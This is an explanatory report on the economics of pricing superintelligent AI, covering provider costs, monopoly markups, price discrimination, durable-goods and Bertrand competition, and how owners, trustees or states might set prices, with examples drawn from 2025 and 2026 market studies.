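# How one or a few providers would price superintelligent AI, and how they compete when AI research is the best use of their computers

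## What AI providers sell, what it costs them, and who the sellers are

An AI provider is a company that trains advanced AI models and sells access to them, or uses them itself. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Providers mostly sell the use of language models, which are programs that take in text, images or files and return answers, computer code or finished office work. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024.

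Suppose one or a few of these companies had superintelligent AI, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. Would they charge whatever price brings in the most profit? And would they keep selling access at all if they could earn more by using the same computers for AI research? Both answers depend on fairly ordinary economics, but the product has unusual costs, so we begin with those.

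### Training and inference

A provider uses its computers for training and inference. Training creates the model. Software adjusts the model's many numerical settings, called parameters or "weights", until its outputs on a vast body of examples are good. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Both use compute, or computing capacity, which consists mostly of specialised chips and the power to run them.

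A provider pays to train a model before it can sell any answers, and the training cost doesn't depend on how many it sells. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the industry, describes a large fixed cost for building a general model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each area of use, and low variable costs for operating it. One customer's use of the weights also doesn't prevent another customer from using them. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as sales grow, which economists call economies of scale.

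Developing an AI model costs much more than the training run that produces the released version. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and basic research. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public, and final runs made up roughly 23% and 12% of it, respectively.

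If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a later competitor that can see what worked should be able to match it for much less. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, as a company that can skip the exploring should, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the data don't support a firmer conclusion.

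### What one more job costs

Business customers usually reach a model through an API, which connects their own software to it, and they pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens sent to its model and $10 per million tokens the model produced, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a page from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis. At those prices, a job that takes in a million tokens and produces 300,000 costs $5 before any discounts.

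The seller's main cost for that job is chip time. In their estimates, Denain and Wu assumed a rent of between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour for a version of Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard for comparison. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and the cooling. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 14 cents an hour, roughly a twentieth to a tenth of the rent. Most of the rest pays for the chip and the building around it.

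Chips are also scarce. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put their price at tens of thousands of dollars each, with demand still ahead of supply. Earlier that year, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. One more job uses very little power, but it takes up space on a machine that someone else wants to use.

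Our running example is one unit of AI work, such as checking a long contract or fixing a bug in a program. We assume the job uses the equivalent of one chip for one hour and costs the provider $2 to serve. That $2 is the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. It excludes training, because the training bill is the same with or without the extra job.

Whether an extra job costs $2 depends on the time frame. Providers reserve their chips years in advance. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of computing contracts in the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. The company owes 70% of that amount whether or not it uses the capacity. If a chip under such a contract would otherwise stand idle, an extra job costs little more than the 14 cents of electricity. Over a few years, the provider can sign for more or less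 capacity, so the chip's rent also counts and $2 is the sensible figure.

If no chip is idle, the relevant cost of serving a job is the opportunity cost of the compute, which is what it would have earned in the best use the provider gave up. Suppose another customer would have paid $9 for the hour, and the provider's own researchers could have used it for an experiment that adds $15 to later earnings. Serving the job then costs the provider $15, even though the accounts still show $2. The second question, whether to sell at all, depends mostly on the size of this opportunity cost.

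### Markups, elasticity and what buyers keep

Suppose the job sells for $10. The markup is the share of the price above marginal cost, which here is (10 − 2)/10, or 80%. At a price of $4 the markup is 50%, and at $2 it is zero.

A high markup may not bring a high profit, because the $8 earned on each job must first repay the cost of training and research. If developing the model cost $1 billion, the provider breaks even after 125 million jobs at a price of $10. At $2.50 it needs 2 billion jobs, and at $2 it never breaks even. Any business with large fixed costs and cheap copies has this problem, so fierce price competition can greatly benefit customers while ruining the firms that paid to develop the product.

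How many jobs the provider sells at each price depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 3, a provider that raises its price from $10 to $10.10 loses about 3% of its jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, it loses 0.5% of them and takes in more money while doing less work. A single seller usually faces a higher elasticity than the market as a whole, because a customer who leaves one provider may go to another.

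Buyers also gain consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. Suppose a job costs the provider $2 to serve and is worth $50, $12 and $4 to three buyers. At a price of $10, the first two buy it and their surplus is $40 and $2, or $42 in total, while the provider earns $16 above its serving costs. The third doesn't buy, so the $2 by which the job's value exceeds its cost is lost. At a price of $2, all three buy and their surplus is $60, but the provider has nothing to put towards training. The higher price therefore reduces buyers' surplus by $18, of which $16 goes to the provider and $2 is lost. The split would be different with other buyers.

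A monopoly is a market with one seller, and an oligopoly is a market with a few sellers, each large enough that its price affects what the others can charge.

### The sellers in late 2026

The AI market was close to a monopoly in 2023, but several providers soon competed in it. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft of their study in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead and OpenAI had most of the market. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had models that outscored the original GPT-4.

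By 2026 the market was "highly oligopolistic" but its leadership was highly contested, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The brief counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Most of them have little effect on prices at the top of the market. Only 8 had a model that gave the best available performance for its price, and a model typically held that position for only a few months.

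Three companies are at the frontier, the highest level of AI capability at a given time: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes GPT; and Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses to compare models over time. All three companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell only access to the models.

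They are also three of the five developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The other two are Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google already faces an opportunity cost when it rents chips to companies whose models compete with its own, because its own laboratory can't use those chips.

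Some sellers behind the frontier offer open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Any firm with enough chips can sell such a model's output, so the company that trained it cannot set the price. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, from companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Amazon has released an American one, Ergo, and in Europe the French company Mistral makes them.

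How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the measure. Raschka found the first day a closed model had reached each open-weight model's score. By that count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own capability index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. That difference is some reason to doubt the shorter figures, since a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not.

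The lag is also measured against the single best closed model, so a model can trail it and still beat other closed models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index when it came out in October. But the real lag may be longer than measured, because, as Raschka points out, the closed laboratories may have reached any given score earlier with models they had not released.

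Buyers face roughly two markets. In one, a handful of companies sell work that no other model can do yet. In the other, many companies sell work that the best models could do some months ago, and a free model limits what anyone can charge for it.

### What superintelligence would add

Korinek and Vipra concluded that if AI could perform any cognitive task a human can, its market would be the entire economy. Superintelligent AI would be even more capable, and it differs from an ordinary product in two ways that matter here.

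First, the product can do the research that improves it. Very little steel goes into inventing better steel, but a superintelligent model could design its successor, so every hour sold to a customer is an hour taken from that work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", with AI improving AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Leads in 2026 were a matter of months, but the OECD brief lists self-improving capabilities among the market features that might let one firm stay ahead permanently. These points don't settle whether research or sales is the more profitable use of a chip, because a more capable model is worth more to both researchers and customers.

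The second difference is that the model can work in whatever business its buyer is in. A provider that charges a drug company $10 for a job worth $50 to the company might consider entering the drug business itself. Makers of machine tools could in principle enter their customers' businesses too, but they would have to learn the trade first, while a provider would already have the expertise through its superintelligent model.

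This report starts with pricing, first by a single provider with no rivals, then by a few providers with nearly identical models, including the chance that those few keep prices high together. It then tests this theory against prices and accounts from 2025 and 2026. The next part covers how providers divide compute between customers and research, which depends on how much research returns, whether AI can relieve the shortage of chips and energy, and what rivals do in a research race. The last part uses these answers to explain when a provider would sell access to its best model, and when it would keep the model and perhaps enter its customers' businesses.

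## What a single provider would charge, and whether profit would be its aim

A provider with no rivals can set any price, but its customers decide how much to buy at that price. When it raises the price, it earns more on every job it still sells but loses what it earned on the jobs that customers drop. The most profitable price is the one at which the gain and the loss from a small increase are equal.

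### The markup rule

Take the job that costs $2 to serve, and suppose the price elasticity of demand is 2, so a 1% price rise loses the provider 2% of its jobs. If it sells 1,000 jobs a day at $3, a 1% rise brings in 3 cents more on each of the 980 remaining jobs, or $29.40. The 20 lost jobs each earned $1 above cost, so the provider loses $20 on them, and the rise increases its profit. If it sells 1,000 jobs at $5, the same rise gains $49 and loses $60, so the provider should cut its price instead. At $4 the gain of $39.20 and the loss of $40 almost cancel, and the gap shrinks to nothing as the price change gets smaller, so $4 is the most profitable price.

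Now write p for the price, c for the marginal cost and ε for the elasticity. A 1% rise adds 1% of p to each job and loses ε% of the jobs, each of which earned p − c. The two effects balance when p = ε(p − c), or

(p − c) / p = 1 / ε

The left side is the markup, so the most profitable markup is one divided by the elasticity, which economists call the Lerner rule. At an elasticity of 2, the markup is 50% and the price is $4. At an elasticity of 1.25, the markup is 80% and the price is $10.

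Under this rule, the provider multiplies its marginal cost by ε/(ε − 1), which is 2 at the higher elasticity and 5 at the lower one. When chips are scarce and the opportunity cost of the hour is $15, as in the earlier example, the price becomes $30 or $75. The training bill isn't part of marginal cost, so a provider that spent $10 billion on training would charge the same as one that spent $1 billion, if demand and the cost of serving a job were the same.

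A provider may lose little profit by charging far more or less than the most profitable price. Suppose the elasticity is 1.25 at every price and the most profitable price is $10, at which the provider sells 1,000 jobs and earns $8,000 above its serving costs. At $20 it would sell about 420 jobs and earn 5% less. At $5 it would sell about 2,380 jobs and earn 11% less. Customers get more than five times as much work at $5 as at $20, and the provider earns only about 6% less. An owner with some aim besides profit could therefore pursue it without giving up much profit.

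### When customers hardly react to the price

If the elasticity is below 1, the markup rule has no solution, because the markup would have to exceed 100% of the price. Every price rise then increases profit, so a monopolist that wants profit keeps raising the price until customers start to find alternatives and the elasticity is no longer below 1.

When people can also do the work, customers can hire a person instead of using AI. If a lawyer checks a contract for $60, and few customers would give up the check at any lower price, the provider charges just under $60, whatever its own costs are. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for some workers, so its price and their wages move together. In the model, a monopolist restricts the supply of AI to keep its price up, which slows adoption, and those workers' wages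 fall by less than they would under competition. The wages still fall, however, and this lowers the most the provider can charge. If displaced lawyers start checking contracts for $40, the provider can no longer charge $59.

For work that only the superintelligent model can do, the provider could charge up to what the job is worth to the buyer, which could be far above any wage.

Estimates of the elasticity in today's market don't tell us much about what a monopolist would charge. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put short-run elasticities "just above one" and called the estimates preliminary. At 1.1 the rule gives a price of $22 for the $2 job, and at 1.05 it gives $42, so an error of 0.05 in the estimate can nearly double the price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from many developers,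 found a much weaker relationship between price and use. A price 10% lower went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But that figure comes from comparing different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, which hides much of the effect of price.

Both studies also cover a market with rivals, and a monopolist would face a lower elasticity. But over several years customers can reorganise their work around cheap AI, which raises the elasticity. The prices of $4 and $10 are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts.

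### Charging more than one price

A single price loses the provider money because some buyers would have paid more, and others don't buy even though they would have paid more than the job costs to run. In the earlier example, the job costs $2 to run and is worth $50, $12 and $4 to three buyers. The most profitable single price is just under $50, which brings in one sale and a profit of about $48. If the provider could charge each buyer what the job is worth to them, it would earn 48 + 10 + 2, or $60. Everyone who values the job at more than its cost would get it, but the buyers would keep none of the gain.

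Economists call this price discrimination. To do it, the provider has to find out what a job is worth to each buyer and stop those who pay little from reselling to those who would pay a lot. Several common pricing schemes achieve it in part.

One option is to charge for access as well as for use. Suppose a law firm has ten contracts a day, and checking them is worth $20, $18, $16 and so on down to $2. Each check costs the provider $2. If the provider can only set a single price per contract, its best price is $12, at which it sells five checks and makes a profit of $50 a day. If it charges $2 per contract instead, the firm checks all ten and gains $90, so the provider can charge nearly $90 a day for access. This works less well with a mix of large and small customers, because an access fee set for a large firm drives small ones away. The provider then lowers the access fee and charges more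 than cost for use, so that heavy users pay more.

Some subscriptions already come with a monthly allowance of computing that users can spend across many models, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*. API customers instead pay per token, with no subscription and no volume discount. The Toulouse economists interpret this as a sign that providers care more about adoption than about short-term profit, and add that the cost of GPT-4-level capability fell by about 90% in 16 months. The lack of an access fee could equally be a sign of competition, because a provider that added one would lose customers to a rival that didn't, a risk a monopolist wouldn't face.

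A provider can also sell versions of different quality and let buyers choose between them. Suppose a drug company would pay $50 for an answer from the best model and $14 for one from a basic model, while a small shop would pay $12 and $10. Each answer costs $2 to serve. If the provider sells only the best model, it charges $50 and earns $48 from the drug company. If it adds the basic model at $10, the shop buys too. The drug company could now gain $4 by switching to the basic model, so the provider has to cut the price of the best one to $46. It then earns $44 from the drug company and $8 from the shop, for a total of $52.

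If the basic model improves until its answer is worth $30 to the drug company, the best model's price has to fall to $30, and the provider's total earnings drop to $36. The provider would earn more by withdrawing the basic model or making it worse. A monopolist therefore has a reason to keep its cheap model bad at the work its richest customers need.

Price gaps between versions were already large in 2026. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that models which reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as models that don't. Some of that gap may reflect higher serving costs, so it doesn't measure the markup alone.

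The most direct way to charge by value is to charge for the result. In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, how a company should price AI that can replace a remote worker. Amodei said that telling someone with a broken computer to restart it might be worth a dollar or a few cents, while telling a drug company to move part of a molecule from one end to the other might be worth "tens of millions of dollars". If the two answers were equally long, they would cost the same at a price per token.

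Amodei expected some providers to charge for results and others to charge by the hour, as workers do. He also thought plain API access would last, because rapid progress keeps creating uses that nobody has built a product for yet.

Charging for results has problems too. It takes years to learn whether a drug works, and the drug company can claim that its own chemists would have had the idea anyway. The provider also bears the risk that the drug fails for reasons unrelated to its advice. But the provider sees every request, and a superintelligent model could probably estimate what an answer is worth before giving it, and perhaps set the price itself. That would remove much of the uncertainty about value that protects buyers today.

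### A monopolist and a whole economy

So far we have looked at one customer at a time. When most firms in a country use the same AI, its price also affects wages, the cost of living and the number of firms that survive. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model these effects in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*. In their model, a country buys AI from a foreign company, and all the fees leave the country.

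The country has two sectors, which we can call services and manufacturing. Services employs skilled and unskilled workers. Manufacturing consists of many firms making slightly different products, and new firms enter as long as they can cover their fixed costs, which include a domestic licence fee. Manufacturers need both kinds of worker unless they use AI, which replaces all their unskilled workers. Each unit then costs them the wages of some skilled workers plus a usage fee to the AI company. The AI company can also charge each manufacturer an access fee that doesn't depend on use.

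The usage fee makes each product more expensive. The access fee doesn't change the cost of a unit, but each manufacturer must sell more to cover it, so the market supports fewer manufacturers. If the access fee is as large as the licence fee, the number of manufacturers halves for any given level of national income.

A manufacturer can always go back to the old method, and this limits the fees. Athey and Scott Morton call the limit the adoption frontier. It consists of the highest combinations of fees at which a manufacturer still prefers AI when all its rivals use it:

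highest usage fee = old cost × [F / (F + φ)]^(1/(σ − 1)) − skilled wages

Here F is the licence fee, φ is the access fee, and σ is the elasticity of demand for one manufacturer's product. "Old cost" is the cost of making a unit without AI, and "skilled wages" is the cost of the skilled work a unit still needs with AI.

For example, let σ be 2, and suppose a unit cost $20 to make before AI arrived. Once the other manufacturers have adopted AI, the workers they let go have pushed wages down, so the old method that AI competes with costs only $16. A unit made with AI still needs $4 of skilled work. With no access fee, the AI company can charge up to 16 − 4, or $12 a unit. If wages hadn't fallen, it could have charged 20 − 4, or $16. If its access fee equals the licence fee, the term in brackets is one half and the highest usage fee is 8 − 4, or $4, ignoring any further change in wages.

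A monopolist in this model usually charges as much as the frontier allows. Households spend a fixed share of their income on manufactured goods, and the usage fee is only part of a manufacturer's costs, so a 10% higher fee reduces AI use by less than 10% (an elasticity below 1) until the fee is high enough for manufacturers to abandon AI altogether. The main exception is when high fees shrink national income so much that the AI company's own sales fall.

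In the law firm example, a monopolist should keep the usage fee at cost and take its profit through the access fee. Here it typically uses both, because an access fee drives some manufacturers out of business. If a regulator caps the usage fee at $4 in the manufacturing example, the AI company can add an access fee as large as the licence fee, and half the manufacturers close. If the regulator bans access fees but not usage fees, the company charges a usage fee of $12. A cap on one fee shifts profit to the other, so Athey and Scott Morton argue for regulating both.

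The paper's most striking result is "double harm", in which AI hurts displaced workers twice. If a displaced worker's wage falls from $100 to $80 a day while cheap AI lowers the cost of living by 10%, the worker's pay buys only what $89 used to buy. This is the first harm. The second comes when the AI company raises its fees until prices return to their original level, so the pay buys only what $80 used to buy. In standard models of trade and technology, a higher price for a machine helps the workers it replaced, because employers hire some of them back. In this model, manufacturers either use AI or don't, so as long as they keep using it, a higher fee raises prices without bringing back any jobs.

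Double harm isn't inevitable even within the model. It is more likely when skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other in services. When services need the two in fixed proportions, higher fees may raise unskilled wages. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the transition is gradual rather than all-or-nothing, and a monopolist's high price keeps some of the threatened workers in their old jobs. The models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether an employer can use a little less AI and a few more people. That seems plausible for a law firm in 2026, but much less so for a company that has rebuilt itself around superintelligent AI.

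### Do the profits leave the country?

The assumption that all AI fees go abroad fits most of the world fairly well. The three companies at the frontier are American, and a firm in Kenya or Portugal that pays them is buying an import. Share ownership brings a little of the money back. A Portuguese pension fund, for example, can now own part of Anthropic, which completed its first public share sale in November 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). But if Portugal's residents own 2% of the shares, only 2% of the profit belongs to them.

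The assumption is clearly wrong as a description of US trade. Athey and Scott Morton defend it as an approximation for cases where profits stay in the country but don't circulate widely. The approximation is reasonable for a displaced worker who owns no shares, because it makes no difference to them whether the shareholders live in San Francisco or Zurich. It is less reasonable for national income, because a government can tax a domestic company much more easily than a foreign one.

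In Jackson and Kanik's model, the monopolist produces AI at home, so the government can tax its profit. Early in the transition, that profit is too small to compensate the workers who lose out, so the government also has to tax people whose wages AI raises, such as engineers. Later the profit grows large enough to cover the compensation by itself. Total output is still lower than under competition. Keeping the profit at home therefore prevents the loss of national income, but high prices still hold back useful work, and someone has to decide to share the money.

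### Competing with next year's price

Even a company without rivals may have to compete with its own future prices. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that this happens to sellers of durable goods, which a buyer needs only once. Suppose a provider sells permanent copies of its model, and three buyers value a copy at $50 million, $12 million and $4 million. It would like to charge $50 million. But after that sale, it would gain by cutting the price to $12 million for the second buyer and then to $4 million for the third. The first buyer can foresee this and wait. If buyers are patient and the seller can cut its price quickly, it has to start close to the lowest price it would eventually accept. That price is close to the seller's cost if enough buyers value a copy at little more than that.

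The usual solution is to rent the good instead of selling it. A customer who waits a year to rent a machine goes without it for that year. API access is a form of rental, and a company that needs a contract checked by Friday can't benefit from a lower price in March, so Coase's argument mostly doesn't apply.

Some jobs can wait, though. Du found that prices for the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, or roughly 5% a month. A customer who expects prices to keep falling at that rate would expect to save about 50 cents by postponing a $10 job for a month. That is too little to justify delaying most work, but it might be enough to delay rewriting an old program that still runs. The saving would be much larger if the customer expected a far better model soon. A drug company might postpone a $10 million research project for six months if it expected the next model to do the same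 project for $1 million. If superintelligent AI improved quickly, customers could postpone a lot of work, especially research, where they need each answer only once.

New models also make old ones obsolete, which makes buying a permanent copy less attractive relative to renting. Customers of OpenRouter can switch models by changing one line of text, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). The study measures how models lose value by their share of revenue, because the market has grown so fast that a model's revenue can rise while its share collapses. In a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Andrey Fradkin, one of Demirer's co-authors, reported that the average price customers paid stayed fairly flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell. We would expect this if many customers keep moving to newer models instead of waiting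 for old ones to get cheap.

In 2026, competition did much to push down the price of older models. A monopolist could keep an old model expensive, or retire it the day the new one came out, so that customers had no cheap alternative. Coase's argument would apply mainly when the work can wait or when the monopolist sells the weights themselves.

### How other aims would change the price

Everything above assumes that the provider wants as much profit as possible. Suppose instead that its owners also care about their customers, and count each dollar that buyers gain as worth a fraction λ of a dollar of profit. A price rise takes money from the buyers who stay, so the owners value the extra revenue at only 1 − λ of its amount. The markup rule becomes

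(p − c) / p = (1 − λ) / ε

An owner with aims other than profit sets prices as if its costs were different. Suppose a job costs $2 to run. If each sale also gives the owner influence it values at $1, the owner sets the price as if the job cost $1. If each sale strengthens someone the owner wants to hold back, and the owner counts that as a $3 loss, it sets the price as if the job cost $5.

| What the owner wants | Price at elasticity 2 | Price at elasticity 1.25 |
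|---|---|---|
| Profit only | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| Profit, with buyers' gains counting half | $2.67 | $3.33 |
| Profit and buyers' gains equally | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Profit, plus influence worth $1 a sale | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| Profit, minus a $3 loss for each sale that helps a rival | $10.00 | $25.00 |

An owner who valued buyers' gains as much as profit would need outside money to pay for training, or would have to raise the price until the company broke even.

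### Shareholders, founders and trustees

An ordinary company's directors owe a duty to its shareholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis explained that Twitter's directors would have breached this duty by refusing Elon Musk's high offer for the company, even if they distrusted him. The duty is much looser for everyday pricing. American courts generally leave such decisions to directors, who can defend a low price as a way to win customers for later. The duty therefore pushes a company towards the profit-maximising price over the long run, but doesn't force it to charge $10 today.

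Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that promise to weigh the public good alongside profit. According to its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In the formula, these terms allow λ to be above zero but don't set its value. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller, so they offer little guidance.

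The promise might not lower prices anyway. If directors think humanity benefits most from safety research, they may want more profit to pay for it. If they think wide access is dangerous, they may sell less and charge more.

Who controls the company probably matters more than its legal form. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Public shareholders generally can't change the outcome of a vote. The founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust will run the company once enough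 founders have left.

This arrangement protects the founders and trustees if they choose a price below the most profitable one, but it doesn't give them a reason to do so. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The pledge changes who gets the money but not necessarily the price, because profit is as useful to someone who wants to give it away as to someone who wants to keep it. Companies controlled by their founders haven't generally had poor returns, either. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The comparison is loose, because founders of the most promising companies can probably insist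 on keeping control.

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI's business and also owns a stake in it. Its mission is to make advanced AI benefit everyone, which is a reason for low prices, but its grants depend on the value of its stake, which is a reason for higher ones. Suppose such a foundation receives a quarter of the profit and values a dollar it can give away as much as a dollar saved by customers. Each dollar of profit is then worth only 25 cents to it, and it would want a price below cost, at the other shareholders' expense. The more good it thinks its grants do, the closer its preferred price is to an ordinary company's. If it thinks they do ten times as much good per dollar as lower prices do, λ falls to 0.4, and at an elasticity of 1.25 the price is about $3.85.

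All these owners need money, which limits how generous they can be. Amodei told Patel that a company without revenue couldn't raise funds or buy the next year's compute. A monopolist would be freer to give up profit than the companies of 2026, since no rival could take advantage of this to overtake it.

### States, and owners who want power

A government might take control of a provider, or direct it without owning it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario in which security concerns turn the leading AI companies into public-private partnerships within the security state. Carvalho mentions a wartime precedent, when Henry Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers in the Second World War.

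A government that cared equally about its own citizens and its revenue, and not at all about foreigners, would charge domestic buyers $2 and foreign buyers the full monopoly price of $4 or $10. If it also took a large part of the compute for its army, fewer hours would remain for everyone else, and civilian prices would rise.

A single provider might also use its price to harm another country. Athey and Scott Morton point out that a dominant provider could come under the control of a hostile trading partner that wants to weaken the country's industries. Such an owner might sell very cheaply at first. Local firms would dismiss their staff and lose the ability to work without AI, and their government's bargaining position would get worse each year. The owner could then raise the price or threaten to cut the country off, so a low price at first would not be evidence of goodwill.

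A private owner could do the same. Carvalho argues that AI companies with enough market power could harm firms they disliked by denying them access, and could put pressure on whole countries with the equivalent of a national strike. An owner who wants this kind of power has a reason to charge less than the profit-maximising price, because more customers mean more people who depend on the provider. But each sale also makes a customer more capable, and some customers may be rivals for power. The owner would therefore probably charge most buyers a low price, and either charge the few it sees as rivals a very high one or refuse to sell to them.

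Such an owner would lose little profit by holding everyone back. With the elasticity of 1.25 used earlier, raising the price from $10 to $25 cuts sales by about 68% but reduces the provider's earnings above serving costs by only about 9%. Halving the price to $5, to make more people dependent, would reduce those earnings by only 11%.

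## Price competition between a few near-identical models

A monopolist's customers can pay its price, wait or do without. Once a second provider offers an equally good model, they can also switch, and may do so over a price difference of a few cents.

### How two sellers end up at cost

Suppose two providers have identical models, and a job costs either of them $2 to serve. Both start at the monopoly price of $10, where customers buy 1,000 jobs a day. Each provider sells 500 and earns $4,000 a day above its serving costs. If one cuts its price to $9.99, it gets all the customers and earns almost $8,000, while the other earns nothing. The other's best response is to charge $9.98. Each further cut gives up a cent per job but wins back all the customers, so the cuts continue until the price reaches $2, below which the providers would lose money on every job. Neither provider can then raise its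 price without losing all its customers to the other.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this kind of competition in 1883. Economists call the result a paradox because two sellers are enough to bring the price down to marginal cost.

With the elasticity of 1.25 from the earlier examples, customers buy about 7,500 jobs a day at $2, but the providers have nothing left to pay for training. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, illustrate the problem with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone builds a second factory, both owners have to sell at marginal cost, and neither recovers the cost of building. An investor who expects this won't build the second factory. Likewise, a company that expects Bertrand competition has no reason to train a second identical model, and customers may be left with one seller and a price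 of $10.

Bertrand's result holds only if buyers regard the two products as identical and can switch between them for free. The sellers must also have equal costs, and each must be able to serve the whole market. They must not cooperate to keep prices high. The next section covers such cooperation.

### Do AI models meet Bertrand's conditions?

*Up the Stack* (Narayanan and Kapur, 2026) argues that selling the output of AI models meets these conditions unusually well. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier with models that perform alike. Customers can see this because hundreds of public tests compare the models, and the best ones get similar scores.

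But customers don't treat the models as identical. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores, yet handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. No model was the favourite for every kind of work. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, most of its users came from older versions rather than from other companies' models.

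Open-weight models allow a stricter test, because many companies host exactly the same weights. But according to *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), hosts compress the weights in different ways and run them on different software, so speed, reliability and the quality of answers vary. Demirer and colleagues estimated their elasticity of just above one from daily price changes between hosts of the same model. Under Bertrand competition, the elasticity would be enormous, because the cheapest host would take every customer.

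That estimate can't be a good guide to what a host could charge for long. It would put the price of the $2 job at $22 or more, which isn't believable for a free model that 20 other companies may also host. Few customers probably check prices every day, but many would move if a gap lasted. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, relies on this switching and treats hosts' prices as a rough guide to their costs. One host charged the same price for three models of about 70 billion parameters made by two different companies, as we would expect if costs set the price.

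If costs differ, the seller with lower costs keeps some profit. A provider that can do a job for $2 when its rival needs $3 can charge just under $3 and take the whole market. Narayanan and Kapur expect costs to stay close, because research ideas spread fast and the labs have adopted each new method at almost the same time. But Google designs its own AI chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so their costs may already differ. Superintelligent AI could widen the gap by rewriting the software it runs on. If one provider's model finds a way to cut the cost of a job from $2 to $1.80, that provider earns up to 20 cents a job until its rivals find it too.

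Switching providers is easier for some customers than for others. Narayanan and Kapur point to tools that send the same request to any provider. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists some obstacles, such as the difficulty of moving a user's past conversations. Even so, while closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025, those of the four leading American labs had only 23% in July 2026. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* notes that its data exclude large firms with negotiated contracts, and that firms which have tested a model inside their own systems probably switch more slowly.

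Suppose switching would cost a law firm the equivalent of $1 a job. Its current provider can charge up to $3 while a rival charges $2. Providers know this, so they may charge less at first to win customers who will find it hard to leave.

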